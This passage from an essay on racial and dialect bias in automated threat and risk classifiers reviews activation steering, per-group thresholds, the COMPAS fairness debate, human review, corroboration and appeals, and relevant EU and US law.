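Learning the dialect lowered the FPR a little, and the model also caught slightly more of the posts labelled offensive. Learning the related labels lowered the FPR more, but adding dialect to those raised it again. The gap between AAE and other posts stayed at 15 points or more throughout. The dialect labels came from a program that was right only about 78% of the time on a balanced test, which may have weakened the effect. Spliethöver and colleagues say that their models are not ready for production and that the method assumes the human labels are unbiased. Adversarial training makes the same assumption.

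Activation steering needs no retraining. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, uses 7,000 pairs of tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). For each pair, the researchers subtract the model's activations for the SAE version from those for the AAE version, then average the differences to get a "dialect direction". They find the four layers that most influence whether the model continues AAE text in AAE, and add a small amount of the dialect direction at those layers whenever the model reads a text.

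Steering made all six models more consistent. It raised the share of pairs in which both versions received the same sentiment label by 4 to 14 percentage points, while fine-tuning the models on matching examples raised it by at most 5. Scores on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic barely changed. But every model still gave different labels to the two versions in at least 14% of pairs.

The experiment measured agreement rather than wrongful flags, so a threat classifier that flagged both versions of a harmless message would still score perfectly on that message. Steering also requires access to a model's internal signals, which customers of a commercial service usually do not have.

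### Choosing a threshold

If retraining is impossible or does not work well enough, the operator can change the threshold. Raising it for everyone means missing more real threats, and it can leave one group's false positive rate at a multiple of the other's.

The operator could instead set a separate threshold for each dialect. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a biased language model, that AAE wording adds 0.5 to the total from which a classifier calculates its score. A message that scores 0.60 in SAE would score 0.71 in AAE. With thresholds of 0.60 for SAE and 0.71 for AAE, the same content would get the same result in either dialect. But the effect of dialect varies from message to message, and the operator would have to identify the dialect automatically, so the correction would be approximate. Someone who knew the rule could also write threats in imitation AAE to benefit from the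 higher threshold.

Separate thresholds are much harder to defend if the scores are already accurate. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) argue against them for pretrial detention. They assume that every detention does the same amount of harm, expressed as the number of violent crimes it would have to prevent to be worthwhile. As with referrals to the police, detention is then worthwhile above a certain probability of danger, so the policy with the greatest benefit uses one threshold for everybody. They also prove that the best policy with equal FPRs generally needs a different threshold for each race.

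If a court detained Black defendants above a 20% risk of violent crime and white defendants above a 10% risk, it would release a Black defendant with a 19% risk and detain a white defendant with an 11% risk. Reversing those two decisions in 100 such pairs would prevent about eight more violent crimes while detaining the same number of people. Using Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues find that separate thresholds can cause a large loss of public safety. They also argue that a single threshold is a form of equality because it holds everyone to the same standard.

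The proof is sound, but it assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If biased labels have raised one group's scores, a single threshold flags members of that group at a lower actual risk than other people. The separate thresholds in the example, 0.60 and 0.71, correct for this by flagging both groups at the same risk, so they are preferable under the theorem. Whether separate thresholds improve or reduce safety therefore depends on whether the gap between the groups' scores comes from scoring errors or from real differences in risk. The theorem also leaves out long-term effects, such as people no longer talking to the police because they distrust them.

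### Does fairness cost public safety?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the supposed drawback of fairness constraints is mostly an illusion, because critics measure it by arrests. They trained models on COMPAS data, constrained some of them to treat Black people and everyone else more equally, and compared the models' ratings with arrests over the next two years. The article defines its error terms in two opposite ways, and the figures below follow the definitions in its conclusion. They come from a model designed to equalize error rates.

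| | Ordinary model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| *Not rearrested, but rated high risk* | | |
| Black people | 96 of 359 (26.7%) | 27 of 359 (7.5%) |
| Others | 45 of 444 (10.1%) | 12 of 444 (2.7%) |
| *Rearrested, and rated high risk* | | |
| Black people | 200 of 262 (76.3%) | 129 of 262 (49.2%) |
| Others | 90 of 179 (50.3%) | 51 of 179 (28.5%) |

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.5% to 75.9%, which supports the claim that fairness need not make predictions much worse. But the constrained model wrongly rated 102 fewer people high risk and missed 110 more who were arrested again. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, and accuracy counts them equally.

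The constraint also did not make false positive rates proportionally more equal. The rate for Black people was 2.6 times the rate for others before the constraint was applied and 2.8 times afterwards. The largest change was in the number of people rated high risk, which fell by half across both groups combined. Raising the threshold for everyone could have had a similar effect.

A stricter constraint, which required the model to rate an equal share of each group low risk, had a much larger effect. Wrongful high-risk ratings of Black people fell from 63 to 2, but correct ones also fell, from 155 to 12, because the model almost stopped rating anyone high risk.

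Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a missed arrest is not necessarily a missed crime. If police arrest Black people too readily, a model that predicts fewer of those arrests may predict offending more accurately. They accept that a constraint could overcorrect, but say it does not reduce safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in the arrests. This is a good answer for drug offences, for which the records exaggerate the difference between groups, but a weaker one for robbery and assault, where police were less likely to arrest Black offenders. It hardly justifies the stricter model, which missed 250 of the 262 Black people who were arrested again. That model would not reduce safety only if nearly all of those 250 people were innocent or had done nothing that a court would want to predict.

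Neither side has measured actual offending, so the dispute remains unresolved for risk scores. But for a classifier that detects threats in text, readers who know the dialect can count the real threats it would miss at each threshold.

### Reviewers, corroboration and appeals

Evidence on whether human reviewers correct a machine's errors is mixed, and most of it concerns other kinds of systems. Operators still often respond to concerns about bias by saying that a person checks every flag.

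Sometimes nobody properly checks a match made by software. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested at home in Tennessee in July 2025 after face-recognition software matched her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent about five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The software's maker had said that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". One case cannot show how often this happens, though Vagle cites several similar arrests.

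Other reviewers overrule the algorithm but introduce a bias of their own. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges relied on the scores less over time. Among defendants with the same score, Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than white defendants did, and young defendants received sentences almost 30% shorter than older ones did. Leniency towards the young may have been a deliberate correction, since judges often regard youth as a reason for mercy, but the racial gap is harder to justify. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that an algorithm designed to reduce bias in scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".

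An operator can test its reviewers by mixing harmless messages, in several dialects, into the flagged messages they receive and counting how many of the harmless ones they dismiss. Hiding the classifier's score until a reviewer has made a first judgement would also help, because a high score could influence how they read the message. Reviewers need to know the dialect and see the surrounding conversation.

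Corroboration means requiring evidence from outside the message before anyone refers a person to the police or punishes them. In the first section's example, a classifier produced 80 correct flags in each group, and 999 wrongful flags in group A and 1,998 in group B. Suppose an independent check confirms 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirms 5% of the wrongful ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
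|---|---|---|
| Real threats confirmed | 72 | 72 |
| Wrongful flags confirmed | 50 | 100 |
| Precision before the check | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Precision after the check | 59% | 42% |

The check prevents about 2,850 wrongful referrals and misses 16 real threats. Innocent members of group B still face twice the risk, because the check treats both groups' flags alike. The check protects them less if it is not really independent. For example, it adds nothing if a second reader misunderstands the same phrase, or if a gang database lists the person for living in a certain neighbourhood. Corroboration also takes time, so an operator needs a faster route for a message that threatens a named target with an attack that day.

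Operators can notify people whose messages are flagged and let them appeal, because the writer knows best what the message meant. Appeals work well against penalties the operator can reverse, such as a banned account or a lost prison privilege. They come too late for a police visit, and telling a suspect about an investigation can ruin it. In those cases, the operator could delay notice instead of never giving it. Operators can also use successful appeals to find errors and improve the labels. But people with little time or little trust in the process will appeal less, so the absence of appeals from a group does not show that its flags were correct.

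The last option is not to use the classifier. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that their results could support ending automated risk assessment in criminal justice altogether. The case for abandoning a text classifier is strongest if nobody can check the labels by reading the messages, or if the operator will not test how it performs on different dialects. But staff choosing whose messages to read without a classifier may also choose unfairly, so the classifier should be compared with whatever would replace it.

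### What the law demands and forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A program that flags a message because it contains a threat is therefore probably lawful, but one that rates people as likely offenders based on how they speak could be banned.

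The Act classes several other law-enforcement tools as high-risk, including lie detectors and programs that assess the reliability of evidence. Their developers must check the training data for bias and design the tools so that people can oversee them and are aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which removes one obstacle to auditing. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for tools of this kind. The Act does not govern the British government's use of its tool for seized phones in British prisons.

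American law restricts some remedies for wrongful flags. Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, courts apply their strictest test when a public body treats people differently by race. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions showed how hard that test is to pass. A police force that set separate thresholds by race would probably fail it. The legality of separate thresholds by dialect is less clear, because a court might treat dialect as a proxy for race. Better labels, matched examples and audits carry less legal risk because they apply the same rule to everyone.

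Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think the law allows more than this. They cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument that using race to decide which other features a model should use is not necessarily unlawful discrimination. They add that correcting bias that the model itself introduced should not count as affirmative action. A developer cannot assume that a court would accept these arguments.

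People harmed by a biased classifier have limited legal protection. Unequal effects do not violate the equal protection guarantee without proof of intent to discriminate. Some federal laws cover unequal effects, mainly in employment and housing. The Justice Department also had rules against such effects for bodies it funds, including many police forces, but it repealed those rules in December 2025.

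California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 forbids the state from seeking or obtaining a conviction or sentence on the basis of race, ethnicity or national origin. Defendants do not have to prove that anyone discriminated on purpose. They can, for example, present statistics indicating that prosecutors charged people of their race with more serious offences than others who had behaved similarly, or show that a police officer, lawyer, judge, expert witness or juror in the case displayed bias. The legislature extended the Act to older cases in stages, and since January 2026 it has covered felony convictions of any age.

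The Act does not list software among those whose bias counts. A defendant whose case began with a misread message would probably have to show either that an officer or expert adopted the misreading, or that such flags led to harsher charges for one race. The defendant would need to know that a classifier had flagged them to make either argument, and would also need the operator's flag rates by race to make the second.
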